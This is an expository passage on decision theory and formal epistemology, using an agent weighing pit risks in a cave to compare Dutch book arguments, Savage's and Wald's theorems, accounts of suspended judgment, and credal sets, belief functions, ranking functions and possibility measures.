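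5. A rational agent does not leave itself open to a guaranteed loss that it could have avoided.

The laws of probability require that no credence is negative, that a proposition certain to be true has a credence of 1, and that the credences of two incompatible propositions add up to the credence that one or the other is true. Steps 3 and 4 are theorems, although step 4, which Lehman and Kemeny proved independently in 1955, holds only with restrictions on which bets are allowed.

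An agent that suspends judgment about the pit can reject step 1, because it has no single price. It might pay up to 20 cents for the slip on a pit, sell that slip for 60 cents or more, and refuse to trade in between. A bookmaker can't make a sure profit from these lower and upper betting prices. Selling the slip on a pit for 60 cents is equivalent to buying the slip on a clear square for 40 cents, so the agent would pay at most 60 cents for both slips, which together are certain to return $1.

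Step 1 also assumes part of what the argument is meant to prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits this objection to Brian Hedden. To find a price of 40 cents fair, the agent must treat the square as 60% likely to be clear, but its credence that the square is clear is 0.7. If the agent used both of its credences, it would value the purchase at 0.4 × 60 − 0.7 × 40 = −4 cents and turn it down. The bookmaker can exploit the agent only if the agent calculates as though its two credences already added up to 1.

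Step 2, which *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) calls the Package Principle, is doubtful when the bets are in money. Someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might accept either of two bets that risk $2 each, but not both, since losing both would mean walking home. Stating the bets in units of utility removes this difficulty only if the combined utility of several payoffs is the sum of their separate utilities.

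An agent might accept these steps and still doubt that a possible loss makes it irrational. It can refuse to bet, or it may never meet a clever bookmaker. A generous bookmaker could also reverse every bet and guarantee the agent a profit. Hájek raised this last objection and showed that it can be avoided by assuming that agents accept favorable bets as well as fair ones.

On a reading that goes back to Ramsey, the lost money is a sign that the agent gives the same thing two different values. Ramsey wrote that such a person's choice "would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him". The agent in the example pays $1.10 for two slips that are together worth exactly $1, though it would never pay $1.10 for a dollar bill. This answers the objection that the agent could refuse to bet, because it would still value the bets inconsistently. The argument doesn't apply to an agent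 with separate buying and selling prices, which hasn't given two values to the same thing.

### What Savage proved

Betting arguments require a scale of value. *A summary of Savage's foundations for probability*, a LessWrong post, objects that they already assume something like expected utility maximization. Ramsey came close to accepting this in his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, which treats subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people maximize expected utility.

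Savage wanted to derive probabilities and utilities together. *On rereading Savage* (2021) contrasts his approach with two earlier ones. Ramsey and de Finetti took the value of money as given and derived probabilities, while John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took objective probabilities as given and derived utilities. Savage started with only an agent's preferences between acts, which he assumed follow certain axioms.

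| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two acts, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent. |
| Transitivity | If it prefers leaving to [1,3], and [1,3] to [2,2], it prefers leaving to [2,2]. |
| Sure-thing principle | States in which two acts have the same outcome make no difference to its preference between them. |
| Stable values | If it prefers one outcome to another, it does so in every state. |
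| Stable likelihoods | If it would rather bet $1 on a pit in [2,2] than on a pit in [1,3], it would also rather bet $100 that way. |
| Fine division | It can split the states into parts so small that changing the outcome in one part never reverses a preference. |

Two more technical axioms complete the list. The sure-thing principle is the least obvious axiom in the table. Entering [1,3] and entering [2,2] both kill the agent in arrangements A and B. Under this principle, if a rope made both acts survivable there, the agent's preference between the two squares should stay the same. Expected utility satisfies the principle because equal outcomes cancel when we subtract one act's expected utility from the other's. People often violate it in choices that Daniel Ellsberg devised.

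Savage's theorem states that if an agent's preferences satisfy all the axioms, there are probabilities and utilities for which the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The probabilities are unique, and the utility scale is unique apart from its zero and its unit. This is a representation theorem, which means it shows that the preferences can be described this way, without implying that the agent calculates anything.

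An agent's preferences can yield numbers. Suppose someone will toss a coin ten times, and the agent has no preference about which of the 1,024 possible sequences of heads and tails to bet on. If it would rather bet on a pit in [1,3] than on a set of 317 sequences, but would rather bet on a set of 318 sequences than on the pit, its probability of a pit lies between 317/1024 and 318/1024, or about 0.31. More tosses would give a more precise number. We can then work out the agent's utilities from its choices between gambles on the coin. If it is indifferent between leaving and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of death, and we set the utility of leaving at 0 and of death at −1000, then survival has a utility of 500. The 500 points used above represent a preference of this kind.

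An agent that suspends judgment rejects completeness. It may be unable to say whether it would rather enter [1,3] or leave, which is different from being indifferent. An exactly indifferent agent would prefer to leave if leaving earned an extra point, but an agent with no idea how common pits are would probably still be undecided.

Savage's formal definition makes completeness look easier to accept. Mayo-Wilson (2014), in *Notes on Savages Foundations of Statistics*, defines the basic relation between two acts as the agent not preferring the first to the second. Completeness then says only that an agent can't prefer each of two acts to the other, which an undecided agent can accept. But transitivity still creates a problem for this agent. It does not prefer leaving with an extra point to entering, or entering to leaving with nothing. By transitivity, it would not prefer leaving with an extra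 point to leaving with nothing, which is absurd.

One defense of completeness is that an undecided agent can end up worse off through a series of trades. Suppose it starts with the right to leave with an extra point, swaps this for entering, and then swaps entering for leaving with nothing. Neither swap went against its preferences, but it has lost a point. The agent can avoid this by remembering what it gave up and refusing anything worse. Hill describes arguments about sequences of choices as the main point of dispute between Bayesians and their critics. He adds that an agent can give up completeness and keep the sure-thing principle, or do the reverse.

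### Rules that nothing beats

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald proved a related result, the complete class theorem, which doesn't require complete preferences. It is about decision rules, which specify what to do after each possible observation.

Suppose the agent can throw a stone into [1,3]. It has a 90% chance of hearing a thud if the square is clear and a 20% chance if the square contains a pit, where the stone may hit a ledge. The table gives the expected utility of four rules in each state.

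| Rule | If [1,3] is clear | If [1,3] has a pit |
|---|---|---|
| Always enter | 500 | −1000 |
| Enter only after a thud | 450 | −200 |
| Enter only after silence | 50 | −800 |
| Never enter | 0 | 0 |

A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it. Entering only after silence is inadmissible, since entering only after a thud is better in both states. The other three rules are admissible, and each is best for some value of q, the probability, before the throw, that there is a pit. Always entering is best if q is below 1/17, or about 6%. Never entering is best if q is above 9/13, or about 69%. Between these values, entering only after a thud is best.

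A Bayes rule is a rule that is best for some assignment of probabilities. Wald's theorem implies that if there are finitely many states, acts and observations, and the agent may choose between rules at random, every admissible rule is a Bayes rule. Inadmissible rules can look reasonable. For example, tossing a coin to decide between always entering and never entering gives 250 on average if the square is clear and −500 if it has a pit. Listening for a thud does better in both states.

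The proof represents each rule as a point, with its value in one state on the horizontal axis and its value in the other on the vertical axis. Because the agent can randomize, the available points fill a shape with no dents. The admissible rules lie on its upper right edge, and each has a straight line through it that leaves the whole shape on one side. The slope of that line gives the ratio of the two states' probabilities.

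With infinitely many states, the theorem needs further conditions, and some admissible rules are only limits of Bayes rules. For example, a scientist may estimate a quantity by averaging several measurements whose errors follow a bell curve. If the penalty is the square of the error, this rule is admissible, but it is not optimal under any single prior. It is the limit of the estimates a Bayesian would make with wider and wider priors.

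An agent that suspends judgment can accept this mathematics, since it already avoids dominated acts. But it rejects the further premise that it must hold the probabilities that would justify its rule, or choose by them. For example, a maximin agent never enters, because staying out has the best worst case in the table, 0. A Bayesian who thought a pit at least 70% likely would also stay out, but the maximin agent may have no opinion about how likely a pit is.

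Wald's theorem also doesn't determine whether an agent without a stone should enter. Entering is best if q is below 1/3 and leaving is best if q is above it, so both are admissible. The theorem assumes the 90% and 20% chances of a thud are known, though an agent may not know them.

### Does a forced choice reveal a belief?

The agent in the cave can refuse a bet, but it can't refuse to act, because waiting is also an act. It enters [1,3] if it behaves like an agent with a pit probability below 1/3, and leaves if it behaves like one with a higher probability. One might conclude that its choice reveals a preference, and therefore a degree of belief, even if it claims to suspend judgment. Hill notes that many economists identify beliefs with whatever a representation theorem recovers from preferences.

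However, we can infer very little from a single choice. An agent that enters could have any q from 0 to 1/3, and even this range assumes that it maximizes expected utility and values survival at 500. An agent that minded death less could enter with a higher q. Another might have no view and enter because of a coin toss.

An agent that does have credences can also make choices that don't match them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who must name a price for a bet on a complicated formula, knowing only that it is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood. Any price strictly between 0 and 1 exposes this person to a sure loss, so it may be wiser to name 0 or 1 and hope to be right. But a credence of one half may fit the person's evidence much better than certainty either way.

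Even knowing all of an agent's preferences doesn't determine its probabilities without a further assumption. Expected utility multiplies probabilities by utilities, so if one agent thinks a state is half as likely, relative to the other states, as a second agent does, but cares twice as much about what happens in it, the two will make the same choices. Savage gets unique probabilities by assuming that an outcome is worth the same in every state.

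Several choices together can still reveal a mistake. Suppose the agent enters [1,3] but refuses to trade 900 points for a slip worth 1,500 if the square is clear and nothing otherwise. Entering gains 500 points if the square is clear and loses 1,000 if it isn't. Leaving the cave and taking the slip would gain 600 or lose 900, which is better in both cases. No probability of a pit could justify this combination, and an agent that suspends judgment has as much reason to avoid it as a Bayesian does.

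### What is left for outright belief

If credences guide action, it is unclear what outright belief is for. The simplest of several answers MacFarlane surveys is that "believes" is a vague way of attributing a high credence, as "tall" is a vague way of describing height. The word would then be useful in conversation but not in a theory of action, just as physics has no use for "tall".

Brian Weatherson ties belief to the decision at hand. Roughly, you believe something if becoming certain of it wouldn't change any of your preferences about things that matter to you. The economist John Harsanyi gives the example of someone who has assumed for years that their neighbor owns the house next door, but can no longer take this for granted when considering buying it. MacFarlane objects that belief in this sense follows entirely from credences and utilities, so it adds nothing to an explanation of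 what people do.

MacFarlane doubts that Ross and Schroeder's default premises would save effort, as they are meant to. Presumably, a change in expected utility would alert Sam to override the default at the chasm. MacFarlane compares this to letting a teenager drive while the parent stays ready to take over, which saves the parent no work. The objection is strong if the alert requires a full calculation. A simpler alert, such as a rule to reconsider before any drop of more than two meters, would save effort but miss dangers that nobody had thought to include.

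Outright belief also seems to support emotions such as resentment and shame in a way that credence can't. In an example from Lara Buchak, your phone disappears from a room containing one man and two women, and you read that men commit 98% of phone thefts. You may be very confident that the man took it, but resenting him on that basis would be inappropriate. Conversely, David Owens describes someone who is ashamed that their ancestors owned slaves, and so believes it, yet sensibly refuses a bet that wins $1 if it is true and loses $100 if it is false.

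MacFarlane himself thinks that beliefs keep track of what a person would accept as a reason, and that people need reasons mainly to coordinate. Two climbers on a rope can't compare all their credences, but they can agree that soft snow is a reason to turn back. MacFarlane came to this view after PayPal's software blocked his transfer and an employee couldn't tell him why. The software may have been very accurate, but without a reason he didn't know what to do next.

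MacFarlane concludes that it makes no sense to attribute beliefs to an AI that works alone. If so, the agent in the cave needs only credences. His conclusion fits poorly with the hybrid agent, which has nobody to persuade but still plans by treating sentences as true. He also assumes, without a full defense, that explaining rational action requires credences.

### May an agent decline to hold a credence?

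*Judgmentalism vs Non-commitalism* (2015), a blog post with replies from readers, defends judgmentalism, the view that some credence is always at least as reasonable as suspending judgment. The opposing view, non-commitalism, is that we sometimes ought to have no credence when we can't justify a particular number. According to the post, suspending judgment avoids error but also means not trying to find the truth, and one can hold a tentative opinion and revise it later. Under judgmentalism, anyone who criticizes a credence also has to say which other credence would be better.

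One reader replied by asking whether eating less chocolate would reduce the risk of cancer. In the reader's example, the studies conflict, and a grandparent has eaten chocolate for years without getting cancer. This evidence is so weak that the answer depends almost entirely on the prior, and the reader had no confidence in any prior. The author accepted that people with limited abilities may reasonably suspend judgment, but thought that an ideal agent would start with the right prior and never need to. This is little help to an agent that has no way to find the right prior.

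Another reader argued that any credence strictly between 0 and 1 already withholds judgment. Told only the names of three rival theories, this reader would give each a probability of 1/3, but might choose 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 if two of them sounded like versions of one theory. The probabilities in the cave also depend on how the possibilities are counted. Counting two possibilities for [1,3], pit or no pit, gives a pit probability of 1/2, while counting the five arrangements gives 3/5. If a fall lost the agent only 400 points, it would enter when the pit probability was below 500/900, or about 0.56, so it would enter on the first count and leave on the second.

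The same reader claimed that Dutch book arguments make any rational theory based on ranges of credence equivalent to one with exact credences. This holds only for agents that will take either side of a bet at one price. Judgmentalists have a better point that agents shouldn't ignore evidence, but an agent can use the breezes as evidence without assigning a probability to a pit, for example by judging that [1,3] is safer than [2,2].

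### Consistent probabilities can be wrong

Suppose an agent assumes, with no evidence, that p is 0.01. It then calculates a pit probability of about 0.02 for [1,3] and expects to gain 470 points by entering. Its credences obey the laws of probability, so no bookmaker can make a Dutch book against it. Its preferences can satisfy all of Savage's axioms, and its decision to enter is admissible. But if p is really 0.5, the pit probability is 0.6, and agents that reason this way lose an average of 400 points each time they enter.

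An agent that assumes p is 0.5 when the true value is 0.01 is just as consistent, and it will avoid a square that is 98% safe. The arguments of Ramsey, de Finetti, Savage and Wald limit which choices an agent can combine, but they don't require its probabilities to match how often pits occur. Both agents would need evidence from other caves to correct their priors.

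## How can an agent represent ignorance without a single probability?

A single probability doesn't show whether an agent measured it or guessed it. An agent that doesn't know how common pits are needs a way to record its ignorance, or it may later mistake a guess for a measurement.

### Is suspended judgment a credence near one half?

The simplest proposal extends the threshold view of belief to disbelief and suspended judgment. It treats disbelief as a low enough credence, and suspended judgment as a credence too low for belief and too high for disbelief. If the thresholds are 0.95 for belief and 0.05 for disbelief, an agent with a credence of 0.31 that [1,3] has a pit has suspended judgment about it. The philosopher Scott Sturgeon sets out this view in *The Rational Mind* before rejecting it.

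It is hard to decide how wide the middle band should be. A band that contains only 0.5 is too narrow. *Suspending Belief in Credal Accounts* (del Rio, 2022) describes a large lottery with one more winning ticket than losing tickets. A ticket holder's credence in winning should be slightly above one half, but it still seems right to suspend judgment.

Friedman argues against wider bands, and del Rio adopts the argument. Suppose an agent has no evidence about ten distant squares and suspends judgment about each. It also has no evidence about whether all ten have pits or whether any does, so it may suspend judgment about those questions too. If it gives each square a credence of 0.5 and treats the squares as independent, its credence that all ten have pits is 1/1,024, and its credence that at least one does is 1,023/1,024. The middle band has to include both numbers. Adding more squares widens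 the band until it covers everything strictly between 0 and 1, so the agent can believe only what it is certain of.

The argument depends on treating the squares as independent. If the agent instead thought every frequency of pits from 0 to 1 equally likely, its credence that all ten squares have pits would be 1/11. The band would still have to widen as the agent considered more squares, but much more slowly.

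Del Rio thinks that requiring certainty for belief has unacceptable consequences. People believe that their car is where they parked it without being certain. Someone who knows that a raffle has a million tickets and one winner should have a credence of 0.999999 that a particular ticket will lose, so on this view they could never believe that it will. Bayesian updating also never lowers a credence of 1, so a walker who believed that a bridge was sound could not change their mind after seeing a crack in it. Daniel Greco replies that certainty depends on the context, much as practical credences do for Wedgwood. Del Rio objects that someone could refuse to bet their life for a penny that it is 5:26 and still believe that it is.

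Friedman has another argument against the widest band. A table could have any of infinitely many exact lengths, and consistent credences must give almost all of them 0. The agent should be free to suspend judgment about each of these lengths, but a credence of 0 makes it certain, without evidence, that the table does not have that length. Del Rio (2022) replies in *Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1* that some lengths must get 0 for consistency but no particular length has to, so an agent without evidence can still suspend judgment about each one.

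### Is it a wide range of confidence?

Sturgeon objects to the threshold picture mainly because a credence is too precise. In his example, most people have no evidence that would support one number over another for whether there is a foul-smelling vinegar factory in the English town of Slough. He therefore proposes that suspending judgment means having a wide enough range of confidence.

As Friedman (2022), in *Committed Neutrality in the Rational Mind*, explains, Sturgeon thinks of confidence as a mixture of attraction to a proposition, repulsion from it and neutrality. If these have strengths a, r and n, the range of confidence runs from

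a/(a + r + n) to (a + n)/(a + r + n).

The width of the range is neutrality's share of the total. On Friedman's reading, a person suspends judgment when this share is larger than that of either attraction or repulsion. For a range centered on 0.5, the width must be more than 1/3, so neither a range from 0.4 to 0.6 nor an exact credence of 0.5, which has zero width, counts as suspending judgment.

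Friedman finds this hard to accept, because she can suspend judgment about whether a fair coin will land heads. A religious agnostic who became convinced that the chance of their god existing was exactly 50% would not become less agnostic. Sturgeon thinks being 50% sure of rain means taking a side in every possibility, accepting rain in half of them and rejecting it in the other half. But Friedman thinks leaving both kinds of possibility open is a good description of being undecided.

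Del Rio also tests ranges with a mystery urn. You know only that it contains at least one marble and that every marble is blue or red. You may suspend judgment about whether the next marble drawn will be blue, whether all the marbles drawn will be, and whether some will be. Yet you should be more confident that some will be blue than that all will. If ignorance means a range from 0 to 1, all three propositions have the same range, which can't express this difference in confidence. If a range from 0 to 1 doesn't count as suspension, the theory forbids suspension in a case where it seems appropriate.

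This is a serious problem for an agent that stores only the two ends of each range, but less so for one that stores a set of probability distributions, because the distributions can all rank the propositions in the same order even when the ranges are identical. The only exceptions are distributions that assign probability 1 to the drawn marbles all being the same color, which make the three propositions equally likely.

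### Is it an attitude of its own?

Friedman concludes that suspending judgment is a separate attitude, which no credence or range of credences can replace. In *Suspended Judgment*, she argues that a person could become agnostic about a question without considering it, for example after a blow to the head.

In *A Higher-Order Credal Account of Suspension (and Other Doxastic Attitudes)*, Brössel and Eder object that if suspending judgment were a separate attitude, it should combine freely with belief, as desire does. You can believe that it will rain and want it to, but you can't comfortably believe that it will rain and suspend judgment about it. Friedman can answer that a person might do both and be irrational, just as someone might hold two contradictory beliefs.

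Brössel and Eder keep credences and add another level. Their agent has several strategies for reasoning from evidence to a credence, and weights them by how much it relies on each. Its overall credence is the weighted average of the credences these strategies produce. Whether the agent suspends judgment depends on both its overall credence and its attitude toward that credence.

Suppose one strategy uses p = 0.01, which gives [1,3] a pit probability of 0.02, and another uses p = 0.5, which gives 0.60. An agent that relies on them equally has a credence of 0.31, the same as an agent that has measured p and found it to be 0.2. The threshold picture doesn't distinguish these agents, but the higher level shows that the first is averaging two very different probabilities.

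In *Suspended Judgement Rebooted*, Guilielmo thinks that we don't need even a separate attitude to explain suspended judgment. A pedestrian who sees a car approaching may be unable to judge whether it will stop, and Guilielmo doubts that this commits the pedestrian to anything. On his account, suspension is an inability to judge that results directly from examining the question. The robot that ran low on battery while inspecting a ledge has therefore not suspended judgment, because it lacks a belief due to the battery rather than the inspection. To use this account, a robot would have to record why each answer is missing.

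### Even-handedness depends on how one counts

Under the principle of indifference, an agent with no evidence favoring any of several possibilities gives them all the same probability. As we saw, the result depends on which possibilities the agent counts, so the probability of a pit in [1,3] can be 50% or 60%.

Counting the five arrangements gives 60%, the same as the formula at p = 0.5, because treating all arrangements of pits as equally likely is the same as tossing a fair coin for every square. The agent has therefore assumed that each square has a 50% chance of having a pit, even if it thinks it has assumed nothing. It has also assumed that the squares are independent, so it can't learn from experience how common pits are. After finding a thousand clear squares elsewhere in a larger cave, it would still give the next one a 50% chance of having a pit.

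An agent could instead treat every pit frequency p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. To find the probability of a pit in [1,3], we average the earlier weights over these values. The total weight of the arrangements with a pit in [1,3] averages 5/12, and the total weight of all five arrangements averages 7/12, so the probability is 5/7, or 71%.

| What the agent treats as equally likely | Pit in [1,3] |
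|---|---|
| Pit or no pit in [1,3] | 50% |
| The five arrangements | 60% |
| Every frequency of pits, before the breezes | 71% |

If surviving earned 2,000 points and dying lost 1,000, the agent should enter when the pit probability is below 2/3. It would enter using the first two counts and leave using the third.

Filomeno, in *Suspension of judgment, non-additivity, and additivity of possibilities*, defends a weaker rule, that an agent that knows the possibilities but has no evidence about which is true should be more confident in a larger group of them than in a smaller one. In his example, Indiana Jones knows only that one of ten chests contains treasure, and that one path leads to two of the chests and another leads to the other eight. Filomeno thinks Jones should suspend judgment about where the treasure is, and not give each chest a probability of 10%, but should still be more confident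 in the path with eight chests.

In the cave, four of the five possible arrangements have a pit in [2,2] and three have one in [1,3], so the rule ranks [1,3] as safer without using numbers. The rule also makes the agent more confident that [1,3] has a pit than that it is clear, since only two arrangements leave it clear. That second judgment is wrong at p = 0.2, but the rule wouldn't apply to an agent that knew p, because that agent would have evidence.

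An agent that counts states must also decide when to count two as one. The mathematician John Milnor proposed an axiom that merges two states if each act has the same outcome in both. If the agent is choosing only between entering [1,3] and leaving, arrangements A, B and D merge because entering is fatal in all three, and C and E merge because it is safe in both. The count changes from three fatal possibilities and two safe ones to one of each. Filomeno accepts Milnor's axiom for agents that don't know what the possibilities are, but rejects it for agents that do.

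### Four alternatives to a single probability

Four mathematical representations let an agent leave a question open without choosing an exact credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* compares them in detail. In the table, A is a proposition and E is new evidence.

| Representation | Value of A | Total ignorance | Update on E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credal set | Lower probability = lowest P(A) in the set; upper probability = highest P(A) in the set | The set contains every distribution, so an open question gets 0 and 1 | Update every distribution in the set by Bayes's rule |
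| Belief function | Bel(A) = total mass on sets of states inside A; Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A) | All mass is on the full list of states, so an open question gets 0 and 1 | Cut each set down to the states that fit E, drop the mass of any set with none left, and rescale |
| Possibility measure | Π(A) = possibility of the most possible state in A; N(A) = 1 − Π(not A) | Every state has possibility 1, so an open question gets Π = 1 and N = 0 | Remove the states that don't fit E and divide the rest by Π(E) |
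| Ranking function | κ(A) = lowest rank of any state in A; the agent believes A if κ(not A) > 0 | Every state has rank 0, so the agent suspends judgment about every open question | Remove the states that don't fit E and subtract κ(E) from the rest |

The update rule for belief functions is a special case of Dempster's rule, which also combines evidence from different sources. Possibility theory has another update rule, which raises the most possible remaining states to 1 and leaves the others unchanged.

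### Credal sets

The statistician Peter Walley interpreted the lower probability of a pit as the highest price an agent would pay for a slip worth $1 if there is a pit, and the upper probability as the lowest price at which the agent would sell that slip.

Suppose an agent knows that p is between 0.1 and 0.3. Its credal set contains one distribution for each value of p in this range, and it updates each one on the breezes. The pit probability in [1,3] then ranges from 0.17 to 0.42, so the agent would buy the slip for up to 17 cents and sell it for 42 cents or more. For [2,2], the range is 0.83 to 0.92. The ranges don't overlap, so [1,3] is clearly safer.

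The breezes increased the width of the range for [1,3] from 0.2 to about 0.25, so evidence can make a range wider. Sometimes an agent can predict that every possible result will widen the range, an effect called dilation.

If the agent knows only that p is strictly between 0 and 1, the pit probability in [1,3] can be anywhere between 0 and 1, while in [2,2] it is at least 0.8. These ranges overlap, so an agent that stores only their endpoints can't tell which square is safer. But every distribution consistent with what the agent knows gives [1,3] the lower pit probability, so an agent that keeps the whole set of distributions can still rank the squares.

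The philosopher Isaac Levi required a credal set to contain every mixture of its members, because a mixture is a possible compromise between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem with this rule. If a coin is bent in an unknown direction, the set may contain only distributions on which it is biased, some toward heads and others toward tails, but Levi's rule would add one on which it is fair. In the cave, the rule would add distributions on which the pits are not independent, but the range of probabilities for each of the two squares would stay the same.

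Some credal sets also prevent an agent from learning. In the set for p between 0.1 and 0.3, each distribution fixes p at a single value, so inspecting a thousand other squares wouldn't narrow the range. The agent could instead include distributions that spread probability over many values of p. But if it includes every possible distribution over p, some will still make pits very likely however many clear squares it finds, and the range will still run from 0 to 1.

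### Belief functions

Glenn Shafer developed belief functions in the 1970s from earlier work by Arthur Dempster. An agent divides a total mass of 1 among sets of states, and can put mass on a set without dividing it among the members. Suppose a guide who is reliable 80% of the time tells an agent that [1,3] is clear. The agent puts a mass of 0.8 on the set of states in which the square is clear and 0.2 on the full list of states, because the report tells it nothing if the guide is unreliable. Its belief that the square is clear is 0.8, and its belief that the square has a pit is 0. The plausibility of a pit is 0.2, the total mass on sets that include at least one state with a pit there.

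In our example, there is no guide, and the agent knows only that one of the five arrangements is true, so it puts all its mass on the set of five. A pit in [1,3] then has belief 0 and plausibility 1, and so does a pit in [2,2]. Every arrangement has a pit in at least one of these squares, so the agent fully believes that at least one has a pit, but its belief function doesn't rank either square as more likely to have one.

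The credal set ranked the squares because it included the extra information that pits are independent and equally likely in every square. A credal set containing every distribution over the five arrangements wouldn't rank them either, since one of those distributions gives probability 1 to D, where only [2,2] is safe. Every belief function has a credal set with the same lower and upper values, but some credal sets have no matching belief function.

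If the agent has to bet, Philippe Smets's version of the theory turns the agent's belief function into probabilities by dividing the mass on each set equally among its members. This again gives [1,3] a pit probability of 60%, which still depends on how one counts.

### Ranking functions

Wolfgang Spohn's ranking functions represent outright belief with degrees of firmness. Each state has a whole-number rank, which is 0 if the agent doesn't disbelieve the state and higher the more firmly the agent disbelieves it. A natural choice for the cave is to rank each arrangement by its number of pits, since an agent that thinks pits are rare will find two pits harder to believe in than one.

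The breezes rule out the arrangement with no pits. The lowest remaining rank is 1, which belongs to E, so the agent subtracts 1 from every rank.

| Arrangement | Pits | Rank before | Rank after | Probability at p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | [2,2] | 1 | 0 | 55% |
| B | [1,3], [2,2] | 2 | 1 | 14% |
| C | [2,2], [3,1] | 2 | 1 | 14% |
| D | [1,3], [3,1] | 2 | 1 | 14% |
| A | all three | 3 | 2 | 3% |

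Every arrangement with a pit in [1,3] now has a rank of at least 1. The agent therefore disbelieves that there is a pit there, which means it believes outright that the square is clear. If it uses this belief as a premise, it will walk in and, at p = 0.2, face a 31% chance of dying.

The agent also believes that [3,1] is clear and that [2,2] has a pit, so it believes arrangement E as a whole, though E is only 55% likely. Before it felt any breeze, it believed that all fifteen squares other than [1,1] were clear. At p = 0.2, this has a probability of 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5%.

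The problem comes from how ranks combine. An arrangement with k pits has a probability roughly proportional to pᵏ when p is very small, and its rank is the exponent k. To find the probability that one of several arrangements is true, we add their probabilities, but to find the rank, we take the lowest of their ranks and ignore the others. This is a good approximation only if the other arrangements have negligible probability. At p = 0.01, E is 97% likely and there is a 2% chance of a pit in [1,3], so ranking gives a reasonable answer. At p = 0.2, A, B, C and D have a combined probability of 45%, but the ranks are the same.

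One could require a higher degree of belief before the agent acts. The agent believes to degree 1 that [1,3] is clear, so it wouldn't enter if action required degree 2. But ranks alone don't determine how much risk a degree represents, so the agent would also refuse to enter at p = 0.01.

Ranking functions avoid the lottery paradox. If the walker facing fifty snow bridges has no reason to suspect one bridge more than another, all fifty possibilities have rank 0, and the walker suspends judgment about every bridge. In the cave, the agent's belief in safety comes from its decision to rank arrangements by their number of pits. If it gave every arrangement rank 0, it would suspend judgment about all three squares.

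### Possibility measures

Didier Dubois and Henri Prade developed possibility theory from Lotfi Zadeh's work on vague words such as "tall". A proposition is as possible as the most possible state in which it is true, and it is necessary to the extent that its negation is impossible. *П-NeSy* (Baaj and Marquis, 2025) describes possibility and necessity measures as the simplest nontrivial system of upper and lower probabilities.

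A possibility measure matches the ranks if each extra pit makes an arrangement ten times less possible. Before the agent perceives the breezes, an arrangement with no pits has possibility 1, one pit gives 0.1, two give 0.01 and three give 0.001. Afterward, the agent divides the values of the remaining arrangements by 0.1, so the possibility is 1 for E, 0.1 for each of B, C and D, and 0.01 for A. A pit in [1,3] then has possibility 0.1, and the necessity of the square being clear is 0.9. A pit in [2,2] has possibility 1 and necessity 0.9. The other update rule raises E to 1 and leaves the other arrangements at their original values, so a pit in [1,3] has possibility 0.01 instead of 0.1.

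At p = 0.2, the risk of a pit in [1,3] is 0.31, so neither 0.1 nor 0.01 is an upper limit on it. An agent can get a safer measure by starting from probabilities. In an example from Baaj and Marquis, a neural network gives a 90% probability that a handwritten digit is a 0 and 10% that it is a 1, and the corresponding possibilities are 1 and 0.1. One rule that gives these values assigns each state its own probability plus the probabilities of all other states that are no more likely. In the cave at p = 0.2, this gives E possibility 1, B, C and D 0.45, and A 0.03. The possibility of a pit in [1,3] is then 0.45, which is safely above the risk of 0.31.

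Under this rule, a proposition's possibility is never lower than its probability, because the possibility of its most likely state includes the probabilities of all its other states. The agent gets a cautious estimate but loses detail. For a fair coin, heads and tails both have possibility 1, just as they would for a coin the agent knows nothing about.

The four representations give different results because they use different information about the same cave.

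| Information the agent uses | Pit in [1,3] | Pit in [2,2] |
|---|---|---|
| Credal set: p is between 0.1 and 0.3 | Probability 0.17–0.42 | Probability 0.83–0.92 |
| Belief function: one of the five arrangements is true | Belief 0, plausibility 1 | Belief 0, plausibility 1 |
| Ranking function: fewer pits are easier to believe in | Disbelieved | Believed |
| Possibility measure: each extra pit is ten times less possible | Necessity 0, possibility 0.1 | Necessity 0.9, possibility 1 |

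### Can a single distribution record the amount of evidence?

The objection to exact credences is that they don't record the weight of the evidence, as in Keynes's example of the urn. A Bayesian may reply that ordinary probability can already distinguish ignorance from knowledge, so no other representation is necessary.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brian Skyrms and Hannes Leitgeb reply that not knowing a coin's bias differs from knowing the coin is fair in how credences change. A few tosses could change someone's credence in heads a lot if the bias is unknown, but would hardly change it if the coin is known to be fair. An agent can represent this difference with a probability distribution over the coin's chance of heads.

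An agent that treats every value of p as equally likely has a Beta(1,1) distribution over p. If it then inspects ten squares and finds five pits, its distribution becomes Beta(6,6). The probability that the next square has a pit is 0.5 under both distributions, but the variance of p falls from 1/12 to 1/52. If the next square does have a pit, an agent with Beta(1,1) raises its probability for the square after that to 0.67, while an agent with Beta(6,6) raises it only to 0.54.

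This difference also affects decisions in the cave, because the breezes are evidence that pits are common. After feeling both breezes, an agent that started with Beta(1,1) gives [1,3] a pit probability of 71%, while one that started with Beta(6,6) gives it 63%. If surviving is worth 2,000 points, the better-informed agent enters and the other leaves, although both started with a pit probability of 50% for every unvisited square.

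The reply works well for learning, but less well for a single bet. Before observing any breezes, both agents would pay 50 cents for a slip that returns $1 if a particular square has a pit. Critics of exact probabilities think an agent with almost no evidence may reasonably refuse to trade at that price. Treating every value of p as equally likely also applies the principle of indifference, and a different starting distribution would give different answers.

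Walley later developed a model that combines both ideas. The agent uses a set of Beta distributions instead of one, and gives each the same weight, equal to a small number of observations. In one version, an agent that has seen k pits in n squares assigns the next square a range of pit probabilities from k/(n + 2) to (k + 2)/(n + 2).

| Squares seen | Pits found | Range for the next square |
|---|---|---|
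| 0 | 0 | 0–1 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.17–0.33 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.20–0.22 |

The range starts as wide as possible and narrows as evidence comes in, so its width reflects how much evidence the agent has. But the designer chooses the 2 in the formula, and a larger number would make the agent learn more slowly.

### When sources of evidence conflict

Dempster's rule combines two belief functions by multiplying the mass of each set in one by the mass of each set in the other. It assigns each product to the set of states the two sets share, or counts it as conflict if they share none. The rule then discards the total conflict, K, and divides the remaining masses by 1 − K.

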